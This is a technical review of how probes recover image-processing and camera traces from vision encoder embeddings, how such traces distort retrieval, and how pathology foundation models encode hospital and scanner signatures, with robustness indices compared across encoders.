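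Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe that finds information and one that learns the task. A probe's average log loss gives a lower limit on the information the vector carries about a property. Identifying which of two equally common JPEG settings was used takes one bit of information, so if a probe's average loss is 0.3 bits, the vector carries at least 0.7 bits about the setting. A better probe raises this limit, so they recommend using the best one available, however complex.

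A further weakness of control tasks is that accuracy on them partly reflects the vector as well as the probe. A vector that clearly identifies a word makes that word's random tag easy to learn, although the method assumes that vectors cannot help with random tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but other tests had suggested the opposite.

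The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Pimentel and colleagues ask how much information an embedding contains about a property, while Hewitt and Liang ask how easily a simple probe can extract it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on high probe accuracy.

Memorisation is a smaller concern when probing for low-level image traces. The words in Hewitt and Liang's experiments recur in the test set, so a probe can raise its score by memorising their tags. Photographs don't normally recur, so if experimenters shuffled the compression labels, any probe should score at chance on new pictures. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) finds it unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words. Rashtchian and colleagues used neither control tasks nor untrained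 encoders, though they recommend both. They found the same trends with linear and small nonlinear probes.

### When content gives the answer away

Photographers choose their settings to suit the subject. Stojnić and colleagues found that web images with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than images of plots of land. A probe could therefore predict focal length from the presence of a football pitch, even if the embedding did not encode the lens's effect on the image.

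Random assignment solves this problem for processing. If pictures are chosen at random for quality 75, a picture's content doesn't predict its label. Rashtchian and colleagues went further and applied all 30 of their alterations to every image. Including the unaltered original, each picture appears once under each of 31 labels, so content is exactly balanced across the labels.

Acquisition traces cannot be assigned to pictures at random, so Ramos and colleagues hid the central 95% of each picture before probing, because encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet categories from the thin frame that remained. They also kept each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe could not benefit from learning that a certain garden goes with a certain camera.

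Masking weakens the link between a property and image content but may not remove it. A dark frame suggests a night scene, and night scenes need long exposures, so a probe for exposure time may still be detecting the scene. Masking also hides most of the pixels that carry the trace, which could make the trace look weaker than it is.

Matched pairs hold the scene constant. Ramos and colleagues photographed each object or scene with a smartphone and with a digital camera, from the same angle, without flash and with automatic exposure. They then tested whether an encoder could find a photograph's partner among pictures from one type of camera or the other, which depends on distances between embeddings. All the phones dated from 2018 or later and all the cameras from 2014 or earlier, so a difference between the two groups could come from their age as well as their type.

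Evidence from ordinary photographs is harder to interpret. Ramos and colleagues found that, in CLIP's embeddings, an average of 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of device (phone or non-phone), compared with 53.1% for a supervised vision transformer. The photographs were neither masked nor paired, so if people photograph different things with phones than with other devices, subject matter explains part of the 70.0%.

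### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Researchers train the probe after the model, and the model does not use it. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing and describes two experiments on language models with mixed results. In one, researchers repeatedly trained linear probes for a grammatical property, deleting the direction each probe relied on before training the next. The deletion did not necessarily do much damage to the model's predictions, even when probe accuracy was high. In the other, researchers used a probe to adjust a model's internal states, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement.

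Deleting a direction w of length 1 from a vector z gives z − (w · z)w. For the strong encoder in the toy example, w is (0, 1), and the deletion turns (0, 20) into (0, 0). Nearest-neighbour search then returns the right animal or vehicle again, and the output of the classifier that uses only the first number does not change.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites neuroscience research on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

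Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid and found mismatches in both directions between how well linear probes could decode the count from a token and whether that token affected the model's answer. They copied one token's internal state from the model's run on a picture with two shapes into its run on a picture with one. In the middle layers, copying the token of a shape present in both pictures changed the answer from one to two, even though probes recovered the count from such tokens only weakly. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from these tokens more than 90% of the time, but copying them did not change the answer. By then, only the token that summarises the whole picture affected it. The study used one model and artificial pictures, but it shows that probe accuracy can understate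 or overstate a token's effect on the answer.

A more direct test for processing traces is to recompress a picture and check whether the model's output changes. But compression removes fine detail as well as leaving traces, so the change may come from the lost detail.

In practice, a property's effect on distances between embeddings also does not always match how well linear probes recover it. Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on three sets of captioned images in which camera settings and caption topics were weakly, normally or strongly linked. The stronger link consistently made camera type interfere more with the search for matching pictures, but linear probe accuracy showed no such clear pattern.

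### SimCLR before and after the projection head

Rashtchian and colleagues probed a SimCLR model for their 31 labels, using both its 1,024-number embedding and its projection, the 128-number output of the projection head. The training loss applies to the projection. Guessing would score about 3%.

| Probe | Embedding | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.2% | 72.2% |
| One hidden layer, 128 units | 90.7% | 75.8% |
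| One hidden layer, about 16,000 units | 93.6% | 82.8% |

A linear probe scores 16 percentage points lower on the projection head's output than on its input. With the wide probe, the gap is about 11 points, so the output still contains some of the information that seemed lost, in a form that weighted sums cannot recover. The head may have discarded the rest, or a stronger probe might reduce the gap further. Whether SimCLR counts as invariant therefore depends on the layer and the probe.

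The projection is also eight times smaller than the embedding, but size alone does not explain the loss. The probe with 128 hidden units also reduces the embedding to 128 numbers, and it scores about 15 points higher on the embedding than on the projection. A vector of that size can therefore hold most of the information, and the head evidently keeps other information instead.

In the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, the head's output looked much closer to invariant. A probe predicting image orientation was 67.6% accurate on the embedding and 25.6% accurate on the head's output, with chance at 25%. But Chen and colleagues had added rotation to the alterations used in training, so the loss rewarded the head for removing it. Most of the 30 alterations in the later study, such as text overlays and halftone patterns, were not part of SimCLR's training, and nothing in the loss rewarded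 the head for discarding them.

Distorting a property during training does not guarantee its removal either. Although training had included colour distortion, Chen and colleagues' probe could still tell colour from greyscale pictures 97.4% of the time using the head's output, against 80% for guessing. Discarding such information also makes the output less useful for classification. The embedding was more than 10 percentage points better than the head's output for recognising ImageNet categories, which is a good reason to keep the earlier layer.

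The averages in the table also hide large differences between alterations. Rashtchian and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe on SimCLR's embedding erred mostly on changes in hue, brightness and saturation. The probe labelled 45% of pictures with one hue shift as unaltered. It recognised Gaussian blur about as well as probes on the other encoders did, even though SimCLR's training includes blur.

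## What probes recover from image embeddings

In 2023, Rashtchian and colleagues ran an early and broad probing test, using 30 alterations that people can see. They froze six encoders and trained a small probe with one hidden layer on each to recognise the alterations. The encoders included SimCLR, MAE, CLIP and a supervised vision transformer. The other two were ALIGN, which learns from captions as CLIP does, and CAN, which combines MAE's masking with SimCLR's matching of views and also learns to predict noise. The probes' accuracy on the 31 labels was between 93% and 98%, compared with about 3% for guessing.

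In a second, harder test, the probe learned ten broad categories, such as noise, style transfer and "unaltered", from 28 alterations. The test images also included 15 alterations that were not in the training set. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Encoder | 31 labels, all familiar | Ten categories, familiar and new alterations | New kinds of noise only | New styles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 98.3% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 49.3% |
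| MAE | 97.7% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 28.9% |
| SimCLR | 93.1% | 87.3% | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| CLIP | 96.5% | 91.0% | 76.6% | 86.2% |
| ALIGN | 96.7% | 89.2% | 85.7% | 69.6% |
| Supervised | 94.1% | 79.1% | 61.1% | 41.9% |

MAE was best on new kinds of noise and worst on new styles, where CLIP was best. On one style, which makes a picture look like pasta, the probes on MAE and CAN were right less than 4% of the time, well below chance, because they tended to label restyled pictures as unaltered or filtered. Good accuracy on familiar alterations therefore doesn't mean that similar alterations are close together in the embedding space.

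MAE, CAN and SimCLR had the same architecture and the same 300 million training images, so the differences between them probably come from the training method. CLIP and ALIGN were trained on other datasets, so their lead on style may come from the captions or from a larger share of paintings and drawings in their training data.

An embedding can also hold information about both an image's content and how the image was altered. Rashtchian and colleagues trained a network with one shared hidden layer and two outputs, one for the object and one for the alteration. With CLIP embeddings as input, it identified the object correctly in 84.4% of unaltered pictures, compared with 84.6% for a network trained only to identify objects. It identified the alteration correctly 95.5% of the time.

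### From visible alterations to faint ones

Later work examined changes that people hardly notice. Ramos and colleagues probed 47 frozen encoders, of which 24 were contrastive vision-language models, 11 were supervised and 12 were self-supervised. They used only linear probes and tested for four processing properties on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs labelled by species.

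| Property | Possible values | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with full-size or reduced colour channels | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | None, α = 2 or α = 4 | 33.3% |
| Resizing | Original size, half or double the width and height | 33.3% |
| Interpolation | Four averaging rules: bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos or box | 25% |

Some of these changes are more visible than others. Sharpening with α = 4 raises a pixel's value from 100 to 130 if its blurred value is 90, which is easy to see along edges. The JPEG settings are the best test of subtle changes.

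On ImageNet, the best contrastive vision-language encoders exceeded 80% for JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. One of them, a ConvNeXt (a type of convolutional network), was the best of all 47 encoders on every processing property. Many supervised encoders also did well, most of them ConvNeXts, while self-supervised encoders generally did worst. The families overlap, though. The embeddings of SigLIP, a contrastive vision-language encoder, carry less information about JPEG compression than those of other encoders in its family.

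An accuracy above 80% on the JPEG task requires information about both quality and colour. A probe that always identified the quality but guessed the colour setting would score 50%, and one that identified only the colour setting would score 33%. The traces also survive the encoder's preprocessing. Shrinking a photograph from 375 pixels high to 224, for example, reduces the width of the JPEG blocks from 8 pixels to about 4.8. Shrinking also hides the file's original dimensions, so a probe for earlier resizing has to rely on marks such as lost detail.

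Interpolation was the hardest property for every family, although the best encoders still scored well above 25% on both collections. It was probably hard partly because the four interpolation rules compute similar averages, and partly because Ramos and colleagues resized each picture by a random amount of up to 20% in either direction, so the same rule leaves a different pattern in each picture. The encoder's preprocessing then resizes the picture again.

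Stojnić and colleagues found that encoders trained to be more sensitive to traces of this kind were better at distinguishing generated images from real ones.

### Camera makes and settings

To study acquisition traces, Ramos and colleagues needed photographs with intact Exif tags, which most research collections lack. They built FlickrExif by collecting 356,459 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, sampling every month from January 2000 to August 2024. They took at most ten pictures per user per month so that a few prolific photographers would not dominate the dataset.

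| Property | Number of classes | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Camera make | 9 | 11.1% |
| Camera model | 88 | 1.1% |
| Smartphone model | 12 | 8.3% |
| Phone or non-phone | 2 | 50% |
| Exposure time | 16 | 6.3% |
| Aperture | 17 | 5.9% |
| ISO | 16 | 6.3% |
| Focal length | 13 | 7.7% |

With 95% masking, every contrastive vision-language encoder exceeded 20% accuracy for camera make, many exceeded 25%, and some exceeded 30%. Some supervised encoders stayed below 20%, and no self-supervised encoder exceeded 30%. An accuracy of 30% is nearly three times chance, but the probe still gets most images wrong. The gaps between encoder families were narrower than for processing, and self-supervised encoders were the most accurate on some camera settings.

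These results come from a corrected version of the paper. In the conference version, Ramos and colleagues masked 90% of each image, and in their summary of that version they described self-supervised encoders as near-random on acquisition traces. For the correction, they made each encoder's resizing and cropping sizes equal, applied the mask after cropping, and raised the masking to 95%, which they describe as equivalent to the earlier 90%.

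The order of masking and cropping could greatly affect probe results. A common preparation shrinks an image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops it to the central 224 × 224 pixels, keeping 87.5% of the shorter side. A central mask over 90% of the area covers about 95% of each side. If masking comes first, the crop contains only masked pixels, and no probe can beat chance. This may be why some encoders showed almost no camera traces in the conference version.

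Accuracy was higher when more of the picture was visible. In their supplement, Ramos and colleagues attribute this to links between content and camera settings, though a smaller mask also exposes more of the trace itself. The supplement also includes results on ImageNet-ES, a collection of ImageNet pictures that other researchers photographed again under controlled settings. The probes chose among four values each of aperture, ISO and shutter speed, with no masking, and scored well above chance on encoders from all three families. But the ISO values in ImageNet-ES run from 200 to 12,800, compared with 50 to 3,200 in FlickrExif, so some of the differences are probably visible to people too.

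For six encoders, Ramos and colleagues also counted how many of each FlickrExif photograph's nearest neighbours came from the same type of device, phone or non-phone:

| Encoder | Family | Nearest 10 | Nearest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Vision-language | 70.0% | 67.6% |
| SigLIP | Vision-language | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| MoCo v3 | Self-supervised | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| ConvNeXt | Supervised | 57.1% | 55.2% |
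| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 54.1% | 53.0% |
| Vision transformer | Supervised | 53.1% | 52.4% |

The share would be about 50% if the two types of device were equally common and had no effect on the embedding. CLIP's share is unusual, but SigLIP's is much closer to that of the self-supervised MoCo v3 than to CLIP's, so model family alone doesn't predict the share well. Subject matter may explain part of every share.

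### How corruption moves an embedding

Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, measured how corruption moves the embeddings of vision transformers trained to classify ImageNet pictures. If h(x) is the embedding of a clean picture x from class c, and x̃ is the corrupted version, they write

h(x̃) = h(x) + Δ_G + Δ_c + δ

Here Δ_G is the shared displacement, by which the average of all embeddings moves. Δ_c is the extra displacement of the average for class c, and δ is the remaining displacement of the individual picture.

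For example, suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, and noise moves the average cat embedding by (6, 1) and the average truck embedding by (4, −1). With equal numbers of cats and trucks, the shared displacement is (5, 0). The class part is (1, 1) for cats and (−1, −1) for trucks. A cat picture whose embedding moves by (6, 3) has a residual of (0, 2).

Murphy and colleagues added the strongest of five levels of Gaussian noise to 50,000 pictures. They then removed the parts of the displacement one after another and compared the result with the clean embedding:

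| Parts removed from the noisy embedding | Average cosine similarity to the clean embedding |
|---|---|
| None | −0.44 |
| Shared | 0.51 |
| Shared and class | 0.64 |
| Shared, class and residual | 1.00 |

The last row is 1 by definition. The shared part accounts for most of the change in direction, and the class part adds much less. Removing both parts made the vector lengths match less well than removing the shared part alone.

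When Murphy and colleagues corrupted a picture, the embedding coordinate that changed most, out of 768, was usually one of a small set. When they lowered the contrast, fewer than 20 coordinates accounted for the largest change in 95% of pictures. For every corruption they tried, fewer than 50 did so in 80% of pictures. If all coordinates were equally likely to change most, covering 80% of pictures would take about 614. These counts include only the largest change in each picture, so they don't measure what share of the total displacement lies in those coordinates. Some of those coordinates may also vary widely among clean pictures.

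NEO corrects the shared displacement without class labels by subtracting the average embedding of the incoming pictures from each picture's embedding. This works because the average clean embedding is close to zero in classifiers trained this way, at least under the idealised conditions that Murphy and colleagues analyse. In one test, they estimated the average from 50 pictures of a single class, and accuracy on the other 999 classes still rose by more than 3 percentage points. Different kinds of noise also produced averages similar to one another, as did different kinds of blur, so the direction of the displacement carries some information about the type of corruption.

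A large displacement sometimes does little harm to recognition. With Gaussian noise, subtracting the average raised the cosine similarity from −0.44 to 0.49, but classification accuracy rose only from 57.0% to 57.7%. With reduced contrast, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. A linear classifier can produce both results. Its score for class c is w_c · h(x) + b_c, where w_c and b_c are the weights and constant for that class, so a shared displacement adds w_c · Δ_G to the score. The displacement favours some classes over others if this amount differs between them, but leaves the predicted class unchanged if the amount is about the same for all of them.

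These measurements come from fairly heavy corruptions and from the layer just before the classifier, so recompressing a photograph at quality 75 may not produce the same pattern on a smaller scale. But linear probes can predict JPEG settings, which suggests that compression moves many embeddings in a consistent direction, because a linear probe applies the same weights to every image.

### Image quality as a direction

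A linear probe can also predict a number, such as the quality rating that people give a photograph. In *Lost in Read-out*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on 2,000 rated photographs from KonIQ-10k, a collection with naturally occurring flaws. They compared the predicted and human rankings of new photographs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

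| Input to the probe | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Best middle layer of the image encoders in five vision-language models | 0.90–0.92 |
| Vision transformer trained only on ImageNet | 0.88 |
| CLIP's embedding | 0.79 |
| BRISQUE, a set of hand-designed image statistics | 0.67 |
| Encoder with random weights | 0.56 |

Random weights gave 0.56, so training accounts only for the amount above that. The encoder trained on ImageNet came close to the best result without learning from any quality ratings. CLIP's lower figure is hard to compare with the top row because it is for the final output, while the top row is for middle layers.

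Li and colleagues did not assign flaws to the photographs at random, so content may also help the probe, for example if dull subjects tend to be blurred or badly lit.

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the embedding space, and the predicted rating depends on how far a picture lies along it. That direction may combine many separate features, such as blur, noise and exposure. To separate features, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a vector in terms of a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to patch vectors from the inner layers of vision transformers to find features that people can interpret and test by experiment. To look for a compression feature, a researcher could run compressed and uncompressed copies of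 the same pictures through such an autoencoder and check which features change. A successful linear probe doesn't show that compression has its own feature, because a probe can predict compression just as well from information spread across many features.

### When vision-language models describe the damage

A vision-language model feeds an image encoder's output into a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Li and colleagues asked five such models about the quality of photographs and compared the scores each model gave to "good" and "poor" as the next word. The resulting rankings correlated with human ratings at only 0.54 to 0.80. Linear probes on the last layer of the same language models reached 0.84 to 0.91, so most of the loss in correlation occurs when the model converts its internal state into a word.

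Li and colleagues tested this explanation by rewriting one neuron in the last layer so that it passed on the quality information. In the smallest model, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.80 on question wordings that they had not used to fit the edit, but the edit made almost no difference when the question was "Is this a high-quality image?" The improvement is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it appeared in the model's own answers. The unedited answers of all five models also gave more weight to colourfulness and less to sharpness than people do.

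In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), Zhang blurred the part of each picture that a question about its content referred to, then selected 83 cases in which the blur barely changed the answer probabilities of one model, Qwen3-VL. Linear probes on the image encoders of six models distinguished blurred from clean pictures 72% to 79% of the time (chance is 50%), but the most likely first word of the models' answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases.

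Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of at least 0.66 in every model. The subtraction exaggerates the mismatch, since a probe that had learned nothing would still score 0.5 and leave a gap of around 0.4 or more. The selection also guaranteed a low rate of change for Qwen3-VL. An unchanged answer can also be correct, because blurring a picture of a dog doesn't change which animal it shows. The experiment does show that the blur was often detectable in the encoder's output when the answer stayed the same, but the blur was strong and none of the questions were about it.

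Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026), in *DistortBench*, asked 18 vision-language models directly to identify image distortions. They applied 27 distortions at five strengths to 100 photographs, which gave 13,500 test pictures, and had the models choose the right type and strength from four options. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9% and the worst 33.7%, where guessing would score 25%. Three people with imaging experience answered 256 of the questions and averaged 60.2% individually, about the same as the best model, and 65.7% by majority vote.

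Faint damage was harder for some models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 38.4% at the lowest strength and 72.9% at the highest. Scores also varied with the type of damage, averaging 67% on Gaussian blur but less than 27% on the marks left by noise-removal software. Models that reasoned at length did worse than their ordinary versions in four of five comparisons. Goyal and colleagues tested only the models' answers, so a wrong answer could come from missing information in the encoder, from the language model, or from a different idea of what counts as "moderate" blur.

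### What the probes miss

A probe can only return labels from its training set. When Rashtchian and colleagues tested their probes on new alterations, many of the errors were altered pictures labelled "unaltered", including some that had been converted to greyscale or had blurred backgrounds. The label "unaltered" therefore means only that a picture resembles the clean training pictures more than it resembles those with any of the alterations in the training set.

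Probes also recover the type of a change more reliably than its strength. In the test with 31 familiar labels, mistaking medium Gaussian blur for light blur was one of the two most common errors for all six encoders.

Self-supervised encoders scored low on processing traces, but these scores come only from linear probes. Nonlinear probes might recover more of these faint traces, as they did with visible alterations in SimCLR's embeddings.

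A probe direction that predicts quality for one mixture of flaws can fail for another. Li and colleagues trained quality probes on ordinary photographs and applied them to KADID-10k, a collection of clean pictures with artificial distortions added. The probes did no better than the models' own answers, and in two of the larger models they did worse. But when Li and colleagues refitted the edited neuron in the smallest model with ratings from KADID-10k, its correlation with human ratings on new KADID-10k pictures rose from 0.55 to 0.67. The model's last layer therefore contained usable information about the artificial distortions that the probe trained on ordinary photographs had missed.

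## When low-level traces change what a model recognises

A probe can recover a picture's JPEG setting from many embeddings, but that does not show that compression ever changes what a model recognises. Two sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether such traces interfere with recognition. Rashtchian and colleagues found that information about objects and alterations coexists almost without loss, while Ramos and colleagues found that a processing setting can outweigh the object in the picture.

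### Predicting the object and the alteration together

The case for coexistence rests on the small network with two outputs, one for the object and one for the alteration. Rashtchian and colleagues compared it with a network of the same size that predicted only the object, and did so for all six of their encoders:

| Encoder | Unaltered pictures, object only | Unaltered pictures, both tasks | Altered pictures, object only | Altered pictures, both tasks |
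|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 75.95% | 76.04% | 66.25% | 66.14% |
| MAE | 70.12% | 70.18% | 56.32% | 56.08% |
| SimCLR | 74.52% | 74.49% | 63.31% | 63.03% |
| CLIP | 84.56% | 84.43% | 71.57% | 71.38% |
| ALIGN | 84.24% | 84.26% | 70.35% | 70.27% |
| Supervised | 77.80% | 77.69% | 62.87% | 62.67% |

Adding the second task lowered object-recognition accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points on unaltered pictures and 0.28 on altered ones. Among the six encoders, those that carry more information about alterations did not lose more accuracy on altered pictures, though six are too few to establish a trend. Probes on CAN were the most accurate at identifying the 30 familiar alterations, and CAN's object-recognition accuracy also fell the least when pictures were altered, by about 10 points compared with 15 for the supervised encoder.

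However, the design made interference unlikely. Every training picture appeared under every alteration, so relying on the alteration would not have helped the network identify the object. The network also had a trained layer of 2,048 units that could separate the two kinds of information, which a search engine that ranks pictures by cosine similarity lacks.

### Five ways to process the stored pictures

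Ramos and colleagues tested recognition with nearest-neighbour classification, which requires no training on top of the embedding. They used ten neighbours on ImageNet and one on iNaturalist. Before classifying each test picture, they processed the stored pictures in one of five ways. Stored pictures in the same category as the test picture are its positives, and all others are its negatives.

Suppose the test picture is a cat saved at JPEG quality 75, and the store holds one cat and one dog. With equal compression, the test picture's similarity is 0.80 to the stored cat and 0.77 to the dog. Suppose also that a difference in JPEG quality lowers any similarity by 0.05. The five arrangements then give these results:

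| Arrangement | Stored cat | Stored dog | Similarity to cat | Similarity to dog | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | Quality 75 | Quality 75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | Cat |
| All-different | Quality 95 | Quality 95 | 0.75 | 0.72 | Cat |
| Positives-same | Quality 75 | Quality 95 | 0.80 | 0.72 | Cat |
| Negatives-same | Quality 95 | Quality 75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | Dog |
| Uniform | Random | Random | 0.80 or 0.75 | 0.77 or 0.72 | Dog only if the dog alone matches |

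In the negatives-same arrangement, the model picks the dog because the dog picture shares the test picture's compression. The same effect can also correct a mistake. If a second cat picture has a similarity of 0.77 to the stored cat and 0.80 to the dog in the all-same arrangement, the model wrongly picks the dog. The positives-same arrangement lowers the dog's similarity to 0.75, so the model correctly picks the cat, although the encoder recognises cats no better than before.

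Ramos and colleagues plot the accuracy for each arrangement separately. Subtracting the negatives-same accuracy from the positives-same accuracy gives a distraction score, which is zero if the setting has no effect on the answers. For the two cat pictures above, accuracy is 100% in the positives-same arrangement and 0% in the negatives-same arrangement, so the score is 100 percentage points.

JPEG compression had the largest effect on real encoders, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the choice of interpolation rule mostly made no significant difference. Contrastive vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, followed by some supervised encoders, mainly the ConvNeXts. Self-supervised encoders were the least affected. The ranking was similar for how well linear probes recovered processing traces from each type of encoder.

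The uniform arrangement, in which each stored picture gets a random setting, usually lowered accuracy only slightly below the all-same baseline. The drop may be small because, as in the example, a random setting favours the cat as often as the dog, so it corrects some answers and makes others wrong. Encoders get most answers right to begin with, so random settings probably make more answers wrong than they correct. In a large collection, many positives will also share the test picture's setting by chance.

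The all-different arrangement had a similarly small effect. Most robustness tests use this arrangement, with clean pictures in training and altered ones in testing, so an encoder can pass them and still have a high distraction score.

As Ramos and colleagues acknowledge, positives-same and negatives-same are extreme, because the experimenter has to rearrange the whole store around each test picture's true label. But an ordinary collection can produce the same situation for some pictures. If a wildlife archive got its owls from someone with an old camera and its hawks from someone with a new phone, an owl photographed with the phone would be in the negatives-same arrangement.

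### The same scene through another camera

Camera type can interfere with a search in the same way. Ramos and colleagues tested this with PairCams, their 730 matched pairs of phone and camera photographs. They used one photograph of a pair as the query, and the encoder had to rank its partner above photographs of other scenes. Those other photographs came from the partner's type of camera in one version of the test and from the query's type in the other.

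The query and its partner are the same in both versions, so the scene's difficulty cannot explain a difference in the results. Every encoder found fewer partners when the competing photographs shared the query's camera type. The drop was largest for contrastive vision-language encoders. Recall, the share of queries whose partner ranked first, fell from nearly perfect to below 0.85 for some encoders. At 0.85, about one search in seven ranks a photograph of a different scene above the partner.

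This is stronger evidence about cameras than the neighbour counts on Flickr photographs, where subject matter could explain part of the effect. But it is weaker evidence about invisible traces, because some of the cameras date from 2004 to 2008, and people could probably see differences in colour, noise and sharpness between their pictures and those of a recent phone.

### Why both findings can hold

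A trained classifier can ignore some coordinates of an embedding, but cosine similarity uses all of them. In the imaginary strong encoder's embedding, the first number depends on the object and the second depends on JPEG quality. A classifier that used only the first number made no mistakes, but nearest-neighbour search could fail because cosine similarity also uses the second.

Training helps only if the training pictures show that compression is irrelevant. Suppose that all the training cats have quality 75, with embedding (0, 20), and all the training trucks have quality 95, with embedding (10, 0). A linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from both groups calls a picture (x, y) a truck when

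x − 2y + 15 > 0

so compression gets twice the weight of the object. The classifier is right about every training picture. But a cat at quality 95 has the embedding (0, 0) and a score of 15, so the classifier calls it a truck. A truck at quality 75 scores −15 and becomes a cat.

Rashtchian and colleagues balanced alterations across objects, so their network could learn to ignore the alterations. Ramos and colleagues tied the setting to the category in the positives-same and negatives-same tests, and used a method that could not learn to ignore anything. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and in practice much depends on how the training or stored pictures were collected.

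### The hospital's signature in tissue images

Pathology has the same problem, with much more at stake. To diagnose cancer, laboratories cut tissue into thin slices, stain them with dyes and scan them at high magnification. Pathology foundation models turn small tiles of these scans into embeddings, which other software uses to predict a diagnosis. Hospitals use different dyes, procedures and scanners, and these differences leave a signature in the tiles.

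de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types from five medical centres. Using embeddings from ten foundation models, linear classifiers named the centre correctly 93% to 99% of the time and the cancer type 69% to 83% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because every tile carries the stain but some contain too little information to identify the cancer.

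The signature is sometimes obvious. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) show tiles from two hospitals in Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images. One hospital's tiles are markedly more purple. Scanners also affect the embeddings. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) plotted the Phikon-v2 encoder's embeddings of tiles from five Dutch hospitals. Embeddings from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cloud, and those from each of the other two, which had different scanners, formed a separate cloud.

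### The robustness index

De Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index to compare the influence of biology and of the medical centre on an embedding's neighbours. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of every tile and calculated

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

An index above 1 means that cancer type has more influence than the centre. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, scoring 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor, Phikon, which scored 0.84.

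A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre counts on both sides of this ratio, so it pulls the index towards 1 without showing which of the two made it a neighbour. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, released a benchmark called PathoROB, whose version of the index leaves such neighbours out:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

Here SO is the number of neighbours with the same biological class from another centre, and OS is the number with another class from the same centre. The index runs from 0 to 1. Suppose 30 of a tile's 50 neighbours share both its class and its centre, 12 share only the class, 6 share only the centre and 2 share neither. The original index is 42/36 = 1.17 and the PathoROB index is 12/18 = 0.67. When SO equals OS, the original index is 1 and the PathoROB index is 0.5, so scores from the two versions can't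 be compared directly.

PathoROB covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, and Kömen and colleagues found deficits in all 20 encoders they tested. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and tended to be higher for encoders with more training data (correlation 0.692). The Berlin research institute BIFOLD, which helped develop PathoROB, reports that encoders trained on both images and text were among the best. On ordinary photographs, however, vision-language encoders were the most easily distracted, so the ranking of encoder families differs between the two fields.

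The index also leaves out many tiles. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues calculated it from each tile's 11 nearest neighbours, a number chosen by the benchmark's rule. But the first neighbour that shares only the class or only the centre typically ranks about 149th. As a result, only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed to the score, depending on the encoder, and different encoders were scored on different tiles.

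Their alternative gives every tile a margin:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

where d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the same class from another centre, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest with another class from the same centre. If d_SO is 0.3 and d_OS is 0.2, the margin is −0.2, which means that the centre outweighs the biology for that tile. On Camelyon, the median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 encoders. Even so, every encoder had tiles with negative margins. The share of tiles with a margin of zero or less ranged from 9.2% for GenBio-PathFM to 99.3% for Hibou-L.

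The encoders ranked in nearly the same order on the margin as on the index, so the index remains a reasonable way to compare them. The margin is more useful for finding the tiles at risk. Both measures require labels for the centres, and neither can reveal an unlabelled source of interference.

### Newer and fine-tuned encoders

Encoders released or adapted in 2026 score much higher. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) report an average PathoROB index of 0.892 for their new encoder, compared with 0.861 for Virchow2, the best of the six encoders in their comparison. They trained HERO on about 575,000 slides, fewer than a fifth of Virchow2's 3.1 million, so the amount of data alone does not determine the index. They did not include GenBio-PathFM, which has an average index of 0.886 according to Filiot and colleagues and scores higher than HERO on Camelyon (0.862 compared with 0.836).

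Fine-tuning an existing encoder can have a larger effect. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders and raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that trains an encoder to match images of the same tissue across different stains and scanners. Five encoders appear in both studies:

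| Encoder | Index before fine-tuning | After the method of Filiot and colleagues | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
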